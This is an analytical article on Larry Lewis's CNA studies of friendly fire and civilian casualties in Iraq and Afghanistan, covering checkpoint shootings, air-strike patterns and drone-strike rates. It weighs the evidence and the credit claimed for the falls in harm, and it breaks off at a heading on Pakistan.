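# Larry Lewis's civilian casualty studies and their influence on CNA's work on military AI

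## From friendly fire to checkpoint shootings in Iraq, 1991–2008

Larry Lewis is an American operations analyst who studies how soldiers and pilots unintentionally kill people. He works at CNA, a not-for-profit research organisation in Arlington, Virginia, that runs the US Navy's Center for Naval Analyses. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan he reconstructed attacks that had gone wrong, first those in which US forces hit their own side and later those in which they hit civilians. From 2015 to 2017, according to CNA's *Civilian Harm Mitigation*, he was the State Department's senior advisor on civilian protection. Since then he has applied his findings to the debate about military AI, especially weapons that could select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Relying heavily on his casualty studies, he argues that people misjudge the decision to fire often enough that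 having a person make it will not by itself protect civilians.

### Lewis, CNA and the lessons-learned office

Lewis came to the subject from chemistry. His CNA staff biography, *Larry Lewis, Ph.D*, lists a doctorate from Rice University. His scientific background fits CNA's history, because the organisation grew out of operations analysis, in which scientists collect data on what military units actually do and look for patterns in it.

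For about a decade Lewis did this mainly for the Pentagon's lessons-learned office, and an older CNA biography, *Larry Lewis*, lists him as project lead and primary author on many of the office's studies. The office has changed names more than once. It was the Joint Center for Lessons Learned, part of US Joint Forces Command, until June 2004, when its director announced a new name in the center's *Standing Joint Force Headquarters*. By 2013 it was Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis (JCOA), a division of the Joint Staff, and Lewis was CNA's representative there.

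The US government paid for nearly all of this. Military commands normally request the Joint Staff's lessons-learned studies (NDU Press, 2018), and CNA wrote its later papers on civilian harm under a federal contract. Lewis was therefore studying his client's mistakes. This gave him access to operational records that outsiders rarely see, so they can seldom redo his reconstructions from the same evidence.

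### What counts as a mistake

Civilian casualties are civilians killed or injured. Lewis uses "collateral damage" only for harm to civilians who are near a military target that the attacker identified correctly, though people often use the term for any civilian casualty. In a misidentification, the attacker mistakes civilians for combatants and aims at them. Friendly fire, which military papers also call fratricide, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Lewis calls any unintended attack on civilians or friendly forces an "inadvertent engagement".

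International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, imposes two responsibilities relevant to these cases, which Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) call negative and affirmative in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*. The negative responsibility is not to direct attacks at civilians, which requires armed forces to distinguish them from combatants. The affirmative responsibility is to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. The law allows some civilian harm in an attack on a valid target if the harm is proportionate. It also doesn't treat every error as a crime. War crimes are intentional acts or serious negligence, according to a CNA (2018) paper by Lewis on lethal autonomy. A soldier can therefore kill a farmer by mistake without breaking the law. An inquiry limited to whether anyone broke the rules may then close without explaining why the farmer was killed.

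### Reconstructing friendly fire

In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused a significant fraction of US casualties. The Defense Department responded with a test programme in combat identification, which means telling friend from enemy before firing. The programme was eventually renamed the All Service Combat Identification Evaluation Team, and by fiscal year 2000, when the Navy took over its funding from the Joint Staff, it cost about $13.9 million a year, according to the U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, Budget Item Justification*.

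The programme staged mock battles with real equipment. *All Service Combat Identification Evaluation Team*, by Stone, describes one held on the Mississippi coast in September 1995. Opposing aircraft flew in over the Gulf of Mexico against fighters, Aegis cruisers and ground-based missile batteries, whose crews had to tell friend from foe while other friendly aircraft crossed the same airspace. On land, US tanks faced Soviet-built ones while unrelated vehicles drove around the range as distractions. Stone wrote that "data was the product" of the exercise, which did not grade the crews, and listed CNA's naval centre among the contractors. *Team evaluates combat identification*, by Small and Gresback, reports on another exercise in the series, which focused on what to do when two sensors place the same target a kilometre apart. Analysts recorded nearly everything and then worked back to the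 reason the sensors disagreed.

CNA developed its method in these exercises, where friendly fire incidents were simulated. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, the analysts applied the method to real incidents. They first gathered everything available on an incident: the official investigation report, digital records from the combat systems and the data links between them, and press accounts. They used this material to reconstruct the event, establishing what each participant saw, what others told them and where their understanding of the battlefield was wrong. Then they compared the incident with others from different dates and places to look for recurring causes.

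The 2018 CNA paper includes two cases that each look like pilot error alone, but comparing them points to false assurances from the ground that no friendly forces were near. Near Basra on 28 March 2003, two American A-10 pilots saw orange on a column of vehicles and wondered whether it was a recognition panel. They asked their controller, who told them that there were no friendly forces nearby. They concluded that the orange objects were rockets, attacked, and killed a British soldier. Five days earlier at Nasiriyah, a Marine company in a firefight had called for air support without knowing that a sister company had already crossed the bridge ahead of it. A-10 pilots were again assured that no friendly forces were in the area. They made at least eight attacks and, by CNA's count, killed ten or more Marines. The official inquiry into Nasiriyah, whose results appeared in the U.S. Air Force's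 *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004), listed poor communications links and a changed battle plan as factors and found that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had.

CNA counts 19 of 109 US casualties in the 2003 campaign, or 17 percent, as friendly fire. These totals are so small that they presumably cover only the dead. The 19 include the pilot of a Navy jet that a US Patriot missile shot down. If they also include the Marines at Nasiriyah, that single attack accounts for more than half of them, so the percentage is a poor measure of how often such errors happen. There is no obvious trend either. Brigadier General Robert Cone, who ran the lessons-learned office and had teams collecting data alongside the troops during the invasion, maintained that friendly fire was statistically lower than in 1991. But he gave no numbers because several investigations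 were still open, Stars and Stripes reported in *Iraq fratricide rates too high, U.S. says*.

### The strike on the wrong location

One of the 2003 incidents turned CNA's attention to civilians. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, a pilot received information about a threat and associated it with the wrong location, where there were friendly forces with civilians close by. The pilot attacked and caused casualties among both.

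Lewis and Ilachinski do not name the incident. It may have been the air strike on a convoy of US and Kurdish troops in northern Iraq on 6 April 2003, but this is a guess. Either way, the reports of that strike show why an analyst would want more than one kind of source. PBS's *"Friendly Fire" Hits U.S.-Kurdish Forces, Several Casualities* (2003) reports that a Kurdish party official said at least 18 Kurdish fighters had died, while US Central Command's first statement mentioned three possible deaths, one of them a civilian.

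Whatever the incident was, the reconstruction traced it to a report that had been linked to the wrong location, an error CNA calls a misassociation. The incident resembled collateral damage, in which civilians are too close to a valid target, but there was no valid target at that spot. Neither a more accurate bomb nor a better estimate of the blast would have corrected the location. By Lewis and Ilachinski's account, misassociation was one of several causes that nobody had understood before the reconstruction. Because the same error had harmed both soldiers and civilians, a method built to explain friendly fire might also explain civilian casualties.

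That was a reasonable hunch, but it rested on a single, unusually favourable case. Soldiers carry radios and their vehicles feed data links, so friendly fire leaves records on both sides, while an attack on a family in a car leaves records mostly on the side of those who fired. The remedies also differ. Civilians have no transponders, but friendly units can broadcast their positions to each other, which the 2018 CNA paper gives as part of the reason friendly fire proved the easier problem.

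### Checkpoints and convoys

After the invasion gave way to an insurgency, US troops faced fighters without uniforms and suicide bombers in ordinary cars. By Lewis's account, most of the civilian casualties US troops caused in Iraq now came from escalation of force, the steps from warning to shooting that troops take against a person or vehicle that seems threatening, typically at a checkpoint or near a convoy. Soldiers were supposed to signal or shout, then show a weapon, then fire warning shots, then shoot to disable the vehicle or kill the driver. The steps worked poorly. Stars and Stripes' *US seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006) quoted Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, then the second-ranking US commander in Iraq, on soldiers who shouted at drivers but spoke no Arabic, and on warning shots that ricocheted into people.

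Human Rights Watch (2005) had raised checkpoint deaths with US commanders soon after the fall of Baghdad, and in October 2003 it asked for lights, large signs in Arabic, interpreters and a campaign to tell Iraqis how to approach checkpoints. In 2005 US soldiers fired on a car carrying Giuliana Sgrena, an Italian journalist whom kidnappers had just released, and killed the Italian agent Nicola Calipari. The military's investigators then recommended speed bumps, spike strips, bilingual signs and a public awareness campaign. The Committee to Protect Journalists noted in *Pentagon should implement its own recommendations to protect civilians, U.S. forces* that this list was much like the one from 2003.

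In Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), Lewis reports over 500 civilian casualties from escalation of force in the first half of 2005. It is unclear where this number came from, because accounts differ on when the military began tracking these casualties. Lewis and Ilachinski date the tracking to 2004, but a US spokeswoman told Macdonald (2006), of Reuters, that commanders began in July 2005, after the half-year in question. She agreed that the dead and injured since 2003 could number well over a thousand, though three months earlier officials had told Stars and Stripes that an exact count of past casualties was impossible because nobody had tracked them. Perhaps units filed reports from the start and headquarters added them up only later.

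The size of the figure is still plausible. The briefing that Macdonald saw put deaths at an average of seven a week in 2005, or about 180 in half a year. In early 2006, 5 percent of incidents ended in a death and 11 percent in an injury. If the same ratio held a year earlier, 180 deaths would imply around 400 injuries and a total somewhat under 600. Leaked US war logs also support a figure of this size. Truthout's *Iraq* counts 22 civilian deaths in the logs at checkpoints and around convoys in 2004, and nearly 300 in 2005.

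Very few of these people were attackers. A senior military intelligence source told Macdonald that there had been about 4,000 escalation of force incidents in 2005, and that under 2 percent involved a real threat. He could not confirm the figure. The few real attacks could be deadly, though. Chiarelli described a gunner near Fallujah who saved his unit by firing on an approaching car that turned out to be full of explosives.

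### The fall in casualties

In mid-2005, senior leaders ordered US forces to reduce the harm, and the forces changed their tactics and procedures. Lewis and Ilachinski report that casualties then dropped significantly, but they don't say by how much. Published weekly figures show a clear but somewhat later fall, from an average of seven deaths a week in 2005 to four in January 2006 and one by June. The January figure fits with a separate count in Stars and Stripes of more than 30 deaths over eight weeks. No published figure covers the second half of 2005 alone, so the effect of the mid-2005 orders is hard to separate from that of Chiarelli, who took up his post in January 2006.

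Chiarelli's measures are better documented. He wanted gunners to count the people in a vehicle, since suicide bombers nearly always drove alone. He also wanted gunners to have lasers so they could get a driver's attention without firing. His command made videos explaining that an erratic driver might be a distracted mother with a car full of children. In April he ordered an investigation of every serious casualty. Sarah Sewall, a Harvard scholar who later wrote the Joint Civilian Casualty Study with Lewis, told the Mail & Guardian that the fall in checkpoint deaths was part of a broader effort to reduce civilian casualties.

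It is unclear how long the improvement lasted, because two summaries of Thomas Gregory's 2019 study of 154 declassified incident reports, which covers checkpoints in 2006 and 2007, differ on the death toll. Peace Science Digest's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq* says the study found that one civilian was killed a day, which would put the toll back at the level of 2005. Inkstick's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints More Dangerous* says one a day was "killed or injured", which is compatible with a lasting fall. Lewis thinks the shootings continued at a lower level, and he notes that the headquarters in Iraq was still complaining later in the war about too few nonlethal tools and too little training in their use.

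CNA analysed the checkpoint data only after the drop, so its work cannot have caused it. The credit belongs to commanders, who acted under pressure from the press and human rights groups and could devise most of their remedies without elaborate reconstructions of the shootings. CNA gave a clearer account of why the shootings happened. It found that the two main risk factors were that troops misidentified civilians and that they tended to fire at perceived threats from much farther away than self-defence required. These factors probably reinforced each other, since at long range a driver may not have noticed the warning and a soldier cannot count the people in a vehicle. Lewis and Ilachinski add that the signals could also mislead, because some warning lasers were green and drivers took the light as permission to proceed.

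This explanation was also relevant to US troops in Afghanistan, who were running convoys and checkpoints too. Lewis puts the half-year casualty total in Iraq at eight times that of the worst comparable period in Afghanistan, though he cautions that traffic and roads differed. The same two risk factors appeared in Afghanistan, but forces there did not adopt the changes made in Iraq. Nor did they adopt the practice of counting civilian casualties, which in Iraq had been a temporary measure for one type of incident. US and international forces in Afghanistan began to track the civilians they killed and injured only in late 2008, seven years into the war.

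## Civilian casualties in Afghanistan, 2009–2013

Commanders in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian casualties for three years before they began counting them. In 2005 President Hamid Karzai publicly asked the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition, to do less harm. At his request, it adopted rules for approving operations, which became known as the "Karzai 12". In 2007 the coalition's commander issued a tactical directive, a standing order on when troops may use force. Headquarters rewrote it in 2008 after several attacks that each killed many people. One was a bombing at Shindand, in the west, in which AOAV's *Air Power in Afghanistan* (2014) counts 92 civilian dead. Large incidents continued, including a US attack in May 2009 at Bala Balouk, also in the west, that killed at least 26 civilians by the US estimate.

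Lewis and Ilachinski trace the failure to commanders' mistaken assumption that when civilians died, troops had attacked a real target with civilians nearby. Human Rights Watch reasoned similarly in 2008 when it urged the United States not to bomb in support of troops under fire without an adequate estimate of collateral damage. Such an estimate can save people near a target, but it doesn't help when troops have misidentified the target itself.

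General Stanley McChrystal took command of the coalition in June 2009, a month after Bala Balouk. He thought that civilian deaths were undermining the campaign, and on 6 July he issued a stricter directive. The studies Lewis became known for began that year.

### The tracking cell and the studies

The coalition had set up a Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell in 2008 to answer allegations. Every Casualty's *How civilian casualties were "tracked" in Afghanistan* describes a small staff that collected reports from the field and used them to check claims. The cell kept a spreadsheet with the date, place, unit, type of operation and number of civilians harmed in each incident.

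*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) describes how incidents were recorded. The patrol radioed a first report within four hours and sent a fuller one within 24. If a civilian had died, it sent a third report within 72 hours to the legal adviser at headquarters. The cell also compared its records with press accounts. The records go back to September 2007, but Condra and colleagues could not vouch for their consistency before about January 2009. Lewis also dates the first reliable numbers to 2009. The worst attacks therefore make it clear that the earlier directives failed, but the extent of the failure is hard to measure, and no sound baseline from before 2009 exists for judging what came later.

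The military's lessons-learned office produced two studies in 2009, with CNA leading the analysis. One was a "quick look" at Farah, the province that includes Bala Balouk, and the other was a longer second phase. Lewis and Sarah Sewall then wrote the Joint Civilian Casualty Study (2010). Duck of Minerva (2014), a blog on international politics, describes it as work in support of General David Petraeus, who succeeded McChrystal in July 2010. Petraeus wrote its preface.

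As in Iraq, the analysts combined military records with press reports, but this time they worked during the fighting and drew on civil society groups where they could. They also corrected errors in the tracking cell's database. The full joint study and the incident files are not public. The study's executive summary, dated 31 August 2010, is public, and Lewis repeated the main results in later unclassified papers. Where those papers state the central finding, they do not give the number of Afghan incidents behind it. Lewis and Ilachinski put the total number of incidents for all of CNA's work, across several wars, at about 2,000.

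### Half of the casualties

The central finding was that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan, but Lewis has not always put it the same way. The 2013 Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis paper calls misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. The 2018 CNA paper attributes about half of all casualties to it, and Lewis and Ilachinski write that it happened "about half the time", which sounds like a share of incidents. The two shares can differ a lot because a single air strike may kill dozens.

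The share attributed to misidentification also depends on which casualties the analysts included. Of the women and children whom the coalition killed or injured, Condra and colleagues attribute over 16 percent to road accidents and 35 percent to indirect fire, such as mortars and artillery. A road accident is neither misidentification nor collateral damage, so "about half" may well leave such cases out. Some misidentifications are also never discovered. If nobody visits the site or complains, a dead farmer can remain in the records as a dead insurgent, so the true share could be higher than the studies found. The public evidence doesn't allow a more exact figure than "about half".

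Even as a rough estimate, half was enough to show that the military had been working on only part of the problem. It had invested heavily in precision weapons and in software for estimating collateral damage, but neither could correct a mistake about the target itself, as in the 2003 strike on the wrong location. If a farmer is mistaken for a combatant, a more accurate weapon is more likely to kill him.

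Avoiding this kind of error takes time and information. Lewis recommends "tactical patience", which means waiting and looking again when nothing forces an immediate decision. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road that military vehicles often used and suspected them of planting a bomb. The crew did not need to fire immediately, so they moved to another angle and saw that the two were children. Long-range optics can help a soldier tell a long-handled tool from a rifle, and records of an area's normal pattern of life can show that people dig there every week.

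### The girls in Kunar

On 15 May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in the mountains of Kunar province saw four people on the next ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks. According to the 2018 CNA paper, insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day of the previous week, and the ridge was near a position used in earlier attacks. The soldiers thought the four might be improving a fighting position. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across their back. The commander judged them an imminent threat and approved an attack in self-defence.

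An hour later the district police reported that the attack had killed one girl and wounded four others. The girls were between 6 and 17 years old and had been gathering grass for their animals. They had metal sickles to cut it and had taken off their headscarves to carry it in. The soldiers had seen only four people, so they had apparently missed at least one of the girls.

Each clue had an innocent explanation, but the soldiers were expecting an attack and read all of them as signs of one. A second look from another angle might have helped, as it did with the children in the road, and so might someone who knew how local people cut grass. Lewis notes in the 2013 paper that operations alongside Afghan forces tended to cause fewer civilian casualties, and he thinks Afghans may be better at telling hostile behaviour from local custom. But in February 2010, a US sniper team accompanied by Afghan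 police shot a man who had climbed out of a ditch holding what looked like a weapon. The police realised that he was a local farmer only after he was dead.

### Counting strikes as well as casualties

The number of casualties depends partly on how much fighting there is, so CNA also monitored the rate of civilian harm, which is the share of strikes that harm civilians. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes in one year, 50 of which harm civilians, and 500 strikes the next year, 40 of which harm civilians. The number of strikes that harm civilians has fallen by a fifth, but the rate has risen from 5 percent to 8 percent.

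Something similar happened late in the Afghan war. *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (Kolenda, Reid and colleagues, 2016) compares civilian deaths from coalition air operations with the number of sorties in which an aircraft used a weapon. The last column below is calculated from these figures.

| Year | Sorties with a weapon used | Civilian deaths | Deaths per 100 sorties |
|---|---|---|---|
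| 2009 | 2,050 | 359 | 17.5 |
| 2010 | 2,517 | 171 | 6.8 |
| 2011 | 2,678 | 187 | 7.0 |
| 2012 | 1,975 | 126 | 6.4 |
| 2013 | 1,407 | 118 | 8.4 |
| 2014 | 1,136 | 104 | 9.2 |

From 2012 to 2014, deaths fell by 17 percent while deaths per sortie rose by more than 40 percent. CNA's rate of civilian harm differs slightly from deaths per sortie because it counts a strike that kills twenty people only once. Lewis and Ilachinski caution that a rising rate doesn't necessarily mean troops have become careless. The enemy may have moved in among civilians, for example, or the force may have switched to a riskier type of operation.

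CNA calculated such rates every month from data the coalition supplied. In January 2011 its analysts saw the rates getting worse for several types of operation, warned headquarters and explained the likely causes. Headquarters quickly changed how it conducted those operations, and by Lewis and Ilachinski's account both the rates and the numbers went back down. This is the clearest case of the analysis leading directly to a decision. It is weaker evidence that the decision worked, because monthly figures vary and an unusually bad month is often followed by a better one even if nothing changes. Lewis and Ilachinski do not give the figures needed to tell whether the decision worked.

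### Three patterns in air strikes

Air strikes tended to cause more casualties per incident than other kinds of force, so the analysts gave them special attention. McChrystal's directive told leaders to limit strikes on "residential compounds and other locations likely to produce civilian casualties". Troops took more care with compounds, where families might be out of sight indoors, but the analysts found several strikes on gatherings of people in the open among the incidents of 2009 and 2010. The best-known strike of this kind hit fuel tankers hijacked by the Taliban in Kunduz province in September 2009, killing 142 people by AOAV's count. Lewis and Ilachinski do not say whether it was among their cases. Later guidance clarified that the same caution applied outdoors.

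In another pattern, troops under fire called for air support. The strikes were justified as self-defence at first, but some continued after the danger had passed. By then they amounted to offensive attacks, which normally needed separate approval and a more careful check of who else was nearby. Under new guidance, forces were to stop once they had dealt with the immediate threat, unless they obtained that approval.

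The third pattern was the repeat strike, or "double tap". Some news reports alleged that aircraft were deliberately hitting people who had come to help the wounded. Lewis and Ilachinski reject this, saying that crews struck again because they thought the first strike had failed, and that nobody had properly updated the estimate of who was now at the scene. The coalition responded with guidance on follow-on attacks and sometimes with extra surveillance. Outsiders cannot check what the crews intended, but the remedy makes sense either way, because a second strike requires a new check of who is there.

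Lewis and Ilachinski say that all three changes helped, but they don't quantify the effects. Their most persuasive example is a restriction that backfired. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots after the shots had injured a few civilians. The analysts found that this left soldiers without one of their few ways to warn people, and that total harm rose.

### How much casualties fell

Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year of the 2009 changes and continued to fall. Civilian deaths from air operations halved between 2009 and 2010. According to War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, all coalition-caused civilian deaths had fallen by 69 percent by 2012. The decline is more impressive because US troop levels roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010.

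The direction of the change is clearer than its size, because the sources disagree about how many people the coalition harmed. The tracking cell's data, as used by Condra and colleagues, include 4,077 civilian casualties from January 2009 to March 2010, and insurgents caused over 86 percent of them. That leaves fewer than 600 people killed or injured by the coalition by any means in 15 months. Condra and colleagues attribute about 6 percent of casualties to air strikes, but the United Nations figures used by Kolenda and colleagues show 359 deaths from air strikes in 2009 alone. The tracking cell left out people whose civilian status was unclear, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

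It is also hard to say how much of the fall was due to CNA. The joint study is dated the end of August 2010, too late to explain much of that year's improvement, though the 2009 studies could have contributed. At the same time, McChrystal was putting heavy pressure on his officers, and troops were getting better training before they deployed. Kolenda and colleagues list leadership, training and data analysis as the most important factors, but do not separate their effects. Other rules followed. In 2012, after an air strike killed 18 civilians in Logar province, NATO told pilots not to bomb civilian dwellings. The following year, Karzai forbade Afghan forces to request NATO air strikes.

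Researchers also disagree about whether outside pressure reduces civilian casualties. *Air Power, International Organizations, and Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan* reports tentative evidence that international organisations can make air strikes less deadly to civilians. *From Principle to Practice* concludes that demands from humanitarian and political groups had little immediate effect, and that the US military made a serious effort to protect civilians only once its own doctrine called for winning over the population. If that is right, CNA's advice succeeded partly because commanders already wanted it.

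CNA proposed changes, helped to maintain the data and then reported that the changes had worked, so it was in effect evaluating its own advice. CNA says that it has led or contributed to every US assessment of civilian harm mitigation, which leaves no separate official assessment to compare with its own. *Recounting the Dead* (Shortland, Sari and Nader, 2019) provides a more independent check using coalition data for 2010 to 2013. It confirmed that casualties fell overall, but found that the trend depended on whether forces used air power or ground operations. Because its data begin after the 2009 reforms, it cannot show what those reforms achieved.

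### The "win-win" claim

Lewis argues that protecting civilians was a "win-win". In the 2013 paper he writes that the available data showed no apparent loss of mission effectiveness and no increase in friendly casualties. The 2018 CNA paper adds that effectiveness sometimes improved. There are plausible examples. One unit stopped raiding villages and instead carried out a census with local forces, which helped it find fighters hiding among the residents. Another placed snipers in advance so it would not have to call in air strikes on buildings.

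Many soldiers disagreed. On 8 September 2009, insurgents ambushed a US and Afghan patrol at Ganjgal, in Kunar, and its calls for fire support went unanswered. Five Americans, eight Afghan soldiers and an interpreter died. Members of the patrol partly blamed the new rules. The Army's investigation blamed poor planning and weak leadership in the command post. But Petraeus later found that some subordinate commanders had slowed approvals by adding their own restrictions. He banned these additions and stressed the right of self-defence, but required forces to verify that no civilians were present before most other strikes. Civilian casualties caused by the coalition kept falling, which suggests that the extra restrictions had burdened troops without doing much to protect civilians.

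The data on US deaths are mixed. Kolenda and colleagues show that homemade bombs and suicide attacks caused 60 percent of US deaths from hostile fire in 2010, and the rules on air strikes had little to do with those. Deaths in ground engagements, relative to the number of troops deployed, were 7 percent lower in 2012 than in 2006, but in between they rose by 19 percent to a peak in 2010. Kolenda and colleagues attribute the rise to the new troops fighting their way into Taliban strongholds. This is plausible, but the restrictions came in during the same period, and deaths per soldier deployed do not show whether a given firefight had become more dangerous. Open Society Foundations' *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm* goes too far in saying that no empirical evidence supports critics of the restrictions. Kolenda was also not neutral, since he had drafted McChrystal's assessment of the war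 and advised three coalition commanders.

Mission effectiveness is even harder to assess, and the 2013 paper does not explain how the analysts measured it. Kolenda and colleagues point out that night raids increased fivefold between February 2009 and December 2010, so the rules hardly stopped the coalition from attacking. But the number of raids measures activity rather than effectiveness, and former defence officials told Kolenda and colleagues that an insignificant share of the raids caught or killed even a mid-level Taliban leader.

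Condra and colleagues provide the best evidence that avoiding civilian casualties had a military benefit. They compared districts with similar histories of violence and found that a typical coalition-caused incident, with two civilian casualties, led to about one additional insurgent attack in an average district over the next six weeks. (One passage in their introduction gives the figure as six attacks, but the abstract, results and conclusion all give it as one.) The effect was local, lasted for months and was concentrated in Pashtun areas. They attribute it to revenge, and found no comparable lasting effect in Iraq. Felter and Iyengar, two of the four authors, had advised the coalition, and the Air Force helped fund the work.

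So the win-win claim is credible for Afghanistan, at least in the weak sense that nobody has shown a large downside. The Iraqi result is a reason not to assume the claim holds in every war.

### Counting as a way of fighting

Thomas Gregory, the political scientist who studied the Iraqi checkpoint reports, objects to the coalition's reasons for counting civilian casualties. He argues that it began counting to protect its reputation and then used the numbers to calibrate its violence. Commanders wanted enough force to kill insurgents but not so much that they lost the population's support. In his view, the coalition valued Afghan civilians as a means of winning the war, and the spreadsheets encouraged the belief that violence could be kept under control.

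Much of this is undisputed. Lewis and Ilachinski write that the tracking began as a public affairs exercise, and both McChrystal and Petraeus defended restraint as good strategy. The best reply is that a person benefits when a soldier decides not to shoot them, whatever the general's motive. The records also helped the coalition decide when to provide medical care, apologise or pay compensation. Gregory accepts that the measures reduced harm and doesn't want militaries to stop counting civilian casualties.

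Gregory's criticism is stronger as a prediction. An army that protects civilians because it helps them win may stop when it no longer sees the benefit. He points to 2018, when the coalition dropped more than 7,000 bombs on Afghanistan after shrinking the team that tracked and analysed civilian casualties.

### Lessons that stayed in Afghanistan

Lewis was already worried in 2013 that the improvements would not last. His paper of that year, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, condenses four years of studies into nine lessons, and one of his main complaints in it is that US forces kept having to relearn them. The checkpoint lessons from Iraq had not reached Afghanistan, and the lessons pilots learned in Afghanistan did not reach the NATO forces that bombed Libya in 2011. Meanwhile, a US Navy ship in the Persian Gulf, far from either war, caused civilian casualties when it fired on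 a small boat.

Lewis recommended that the military keep its procedures for tracking civilian casualties "on the shelf", so that the next headquarters could track them from the first day. He also wanted officer courses to include real cases, and he wanted a permanent office to take responsibility for the problem. The coalition's tracking cell and a Pentagon working group had brought about much of the progress in Afghanistan, but both dealt only with that country, and nobody had the same job for US operations elsewhere.

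## Drone strikes and the State Department, 2013–2017

In June 2013, two months after the paper on the nine lessons, Lewis completed a classified study of drone strikes in Afghanistan for the lessons-learned office. He compared attacks by drones and manned aircraft from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and found that a drone attack was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties. *US drone strikes more deadly to Afghan civilians than manned aircraft* (Ackerman, 2013) contrasted this result with a May 2013 speech in which President Barack Obama had called conventional airpower "far less precise than drones" and likely to cause more civilian casualties.

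### What "ten times" refers to

Only the study's executive summary is public. The geographer Derek Gregory quoted its main passage in *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (Geographical Imaginations, 2013). The study found that drones caused about as many civilian casualties per "incident" as manned aircraft did, but were ten times as likely to cause them per "engagement". Gregory asked how the two terms differed, since defenders of drones would cite one half of the finding and critics the other. In Lewis's later work, an engagement is any strike, and an incident is a strike that harms civilians. The tenfold figure therefore compares rates of civilian harm, not numbers of deaths.

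Ackerman's opening sentence, that drones "caused 10 times more civilian casualties", is wrong if read as a total. By Derek Gregory's figures, drones released only 5 to 6 percent of the weapons that aircraft used in Afghanistan in that period. If weapon releases are roughly proportional to engagements, a tenfold rate per engagement would mean that drones caused 34 to 39 percent of the incidents and manned aircraft caused the rest.

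Lewis told Ackerman that he could not give the underlying numbers because they were classified. In later work on Pakistan, he wrote that about one in five drone strikes there killed civilians, a worse record than that of drones in Afghanistan. So the Afghan drone rate was presumably below about 20 percent, and the rate for manned aircraft below about 2 percent. The number of incidents behind the ratio is also classified and may have been small.

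The two kinds of aircraft may also have been doing different jobs. If commanders tended to send drones after people in villages and jets after fighters in open country, drones would have the worse record even with equally careful crews. In a footnote to the 2018 CNA paper, Lewis cautions that the result was specific to that period and operational context. In 2013 he was reluctant to estimate rates for other countries, though he thought the general point about imprecision applied there too. The study therefore weakens Obama's claim but does not refute it, since the official praise of drones mostly concerned strikes outside declared war zones. It does refute the simpler idea that a precise aircraft is enough to protect civilians.

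### Why drones did worse

In *Improving Lethal Action* (2014), Lewis describes how the analysts reconstructed every drone strike with civilian casualties to look for recurring causes. One was that drone crews and the analysts who interpreted their video had too little training in patterns of life, telling civilians from combatants, and tactical patience. Lewis didn't think the aircraft itself was at fault. Sarah Holewinski of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, who wrote an article with Lewis, told Ackerman that jet pilots had received clear directives and training on protecting civilians. She and Lewis thought commanders' demand for more drone strikes left less time to train the crews.

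Another cause was the number of people involved. Pilots, video analysts and ground troops might be on different continents, and in several cases someone knew a fact that would have stopped the strike if everyone had known it. Crews also tended to lose sight of what was happening around the target. Using small weapons to limit collateral damage made this worse, because the weapons did not always kill the target, so crews fired again and risked hitting rescuers.

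The 2018 CNA paper also cites overconfidence as a cause. Forces assumed that drones were safe because they had good cameras and precise missiles, and adopted weaker targeting procedures as a result. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. They can see the more concrete causes in an attack from earlier in 2010, because the military released much of its investigation.

### The Uruzgan strike

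Early on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team landed in Uruzgan province with Afghan soldiers and police to carry out a search after daybreak. While they waited for light, they received intelligence that insurgents were about to attack. A Predator drone supporting them spotted two cars driving toward the team.

The crew flying the Predator were at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The analysts trained to interpret its video were at Hurlburt in Florida, and they typed what they saw into a chat channel. The team in Uruzgan had no access to the chat and relied on what the crew told them.

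According to Lewis's reconstruction, the crew watched the cars for about three and a half hours. The cars changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the team. A pickup truck joined them on the way. The analysts reported two children, whom they also described as adolescents, but the crew called them "teenagers" and later "military aged males". When the analysts thought the vehicles were leaving the area, the crew suggested that they might be flanking the team. The crew also told the team that the analysts had seen two weapons in a particular vehicle, but the analysts had not reported this.

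The team called for an air strike, and helicopters carried it out. The drone supplied the information but did not fire. The pilots had heard about weapons and men of military age but not about children. They hit the vehicles with missiles, then fired rockets at people outside them. They stopped when they saw people running in the bright colours that Afghan women wear. The strike killed or injured dozens of civilians.

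Separate channels explain part of this, because the team would have heard the word "children" if the analysts had been on the radio. But the crew had the analysts' reports and chose not to believe them. One said, "I really doubt that 'children' call." The headquarters in Kandahar could also read the chat. The crew broke the rules of engagement by treating the pickup as hostile merely because it had joined the other vehicles. The military's inquiry found no urgent need to attack.

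Derek Gregory, who has also studied the strike, thinks better equipment would not have solved the problem. He argues that live video makes drone crews feel as if they are beside the troops on the ground, and so they see nearly everything Afghans do as a threat. The crew's remarks fit this explanation at least as well as one based on poor communications.

The Uruzgan strike happened before the period Lewis studied, so it is not one of the cases behind the tenfold figure. A count based on which aircraft fired would also attribute it to manned aircraft. Many other manned strikes relied on drone video, and Derek Gregory asked whether the study had separated drones that fired from drones that only watched. If it did not, it may have missed some of the mistakes that began with a drone.

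### Pakistan from public data

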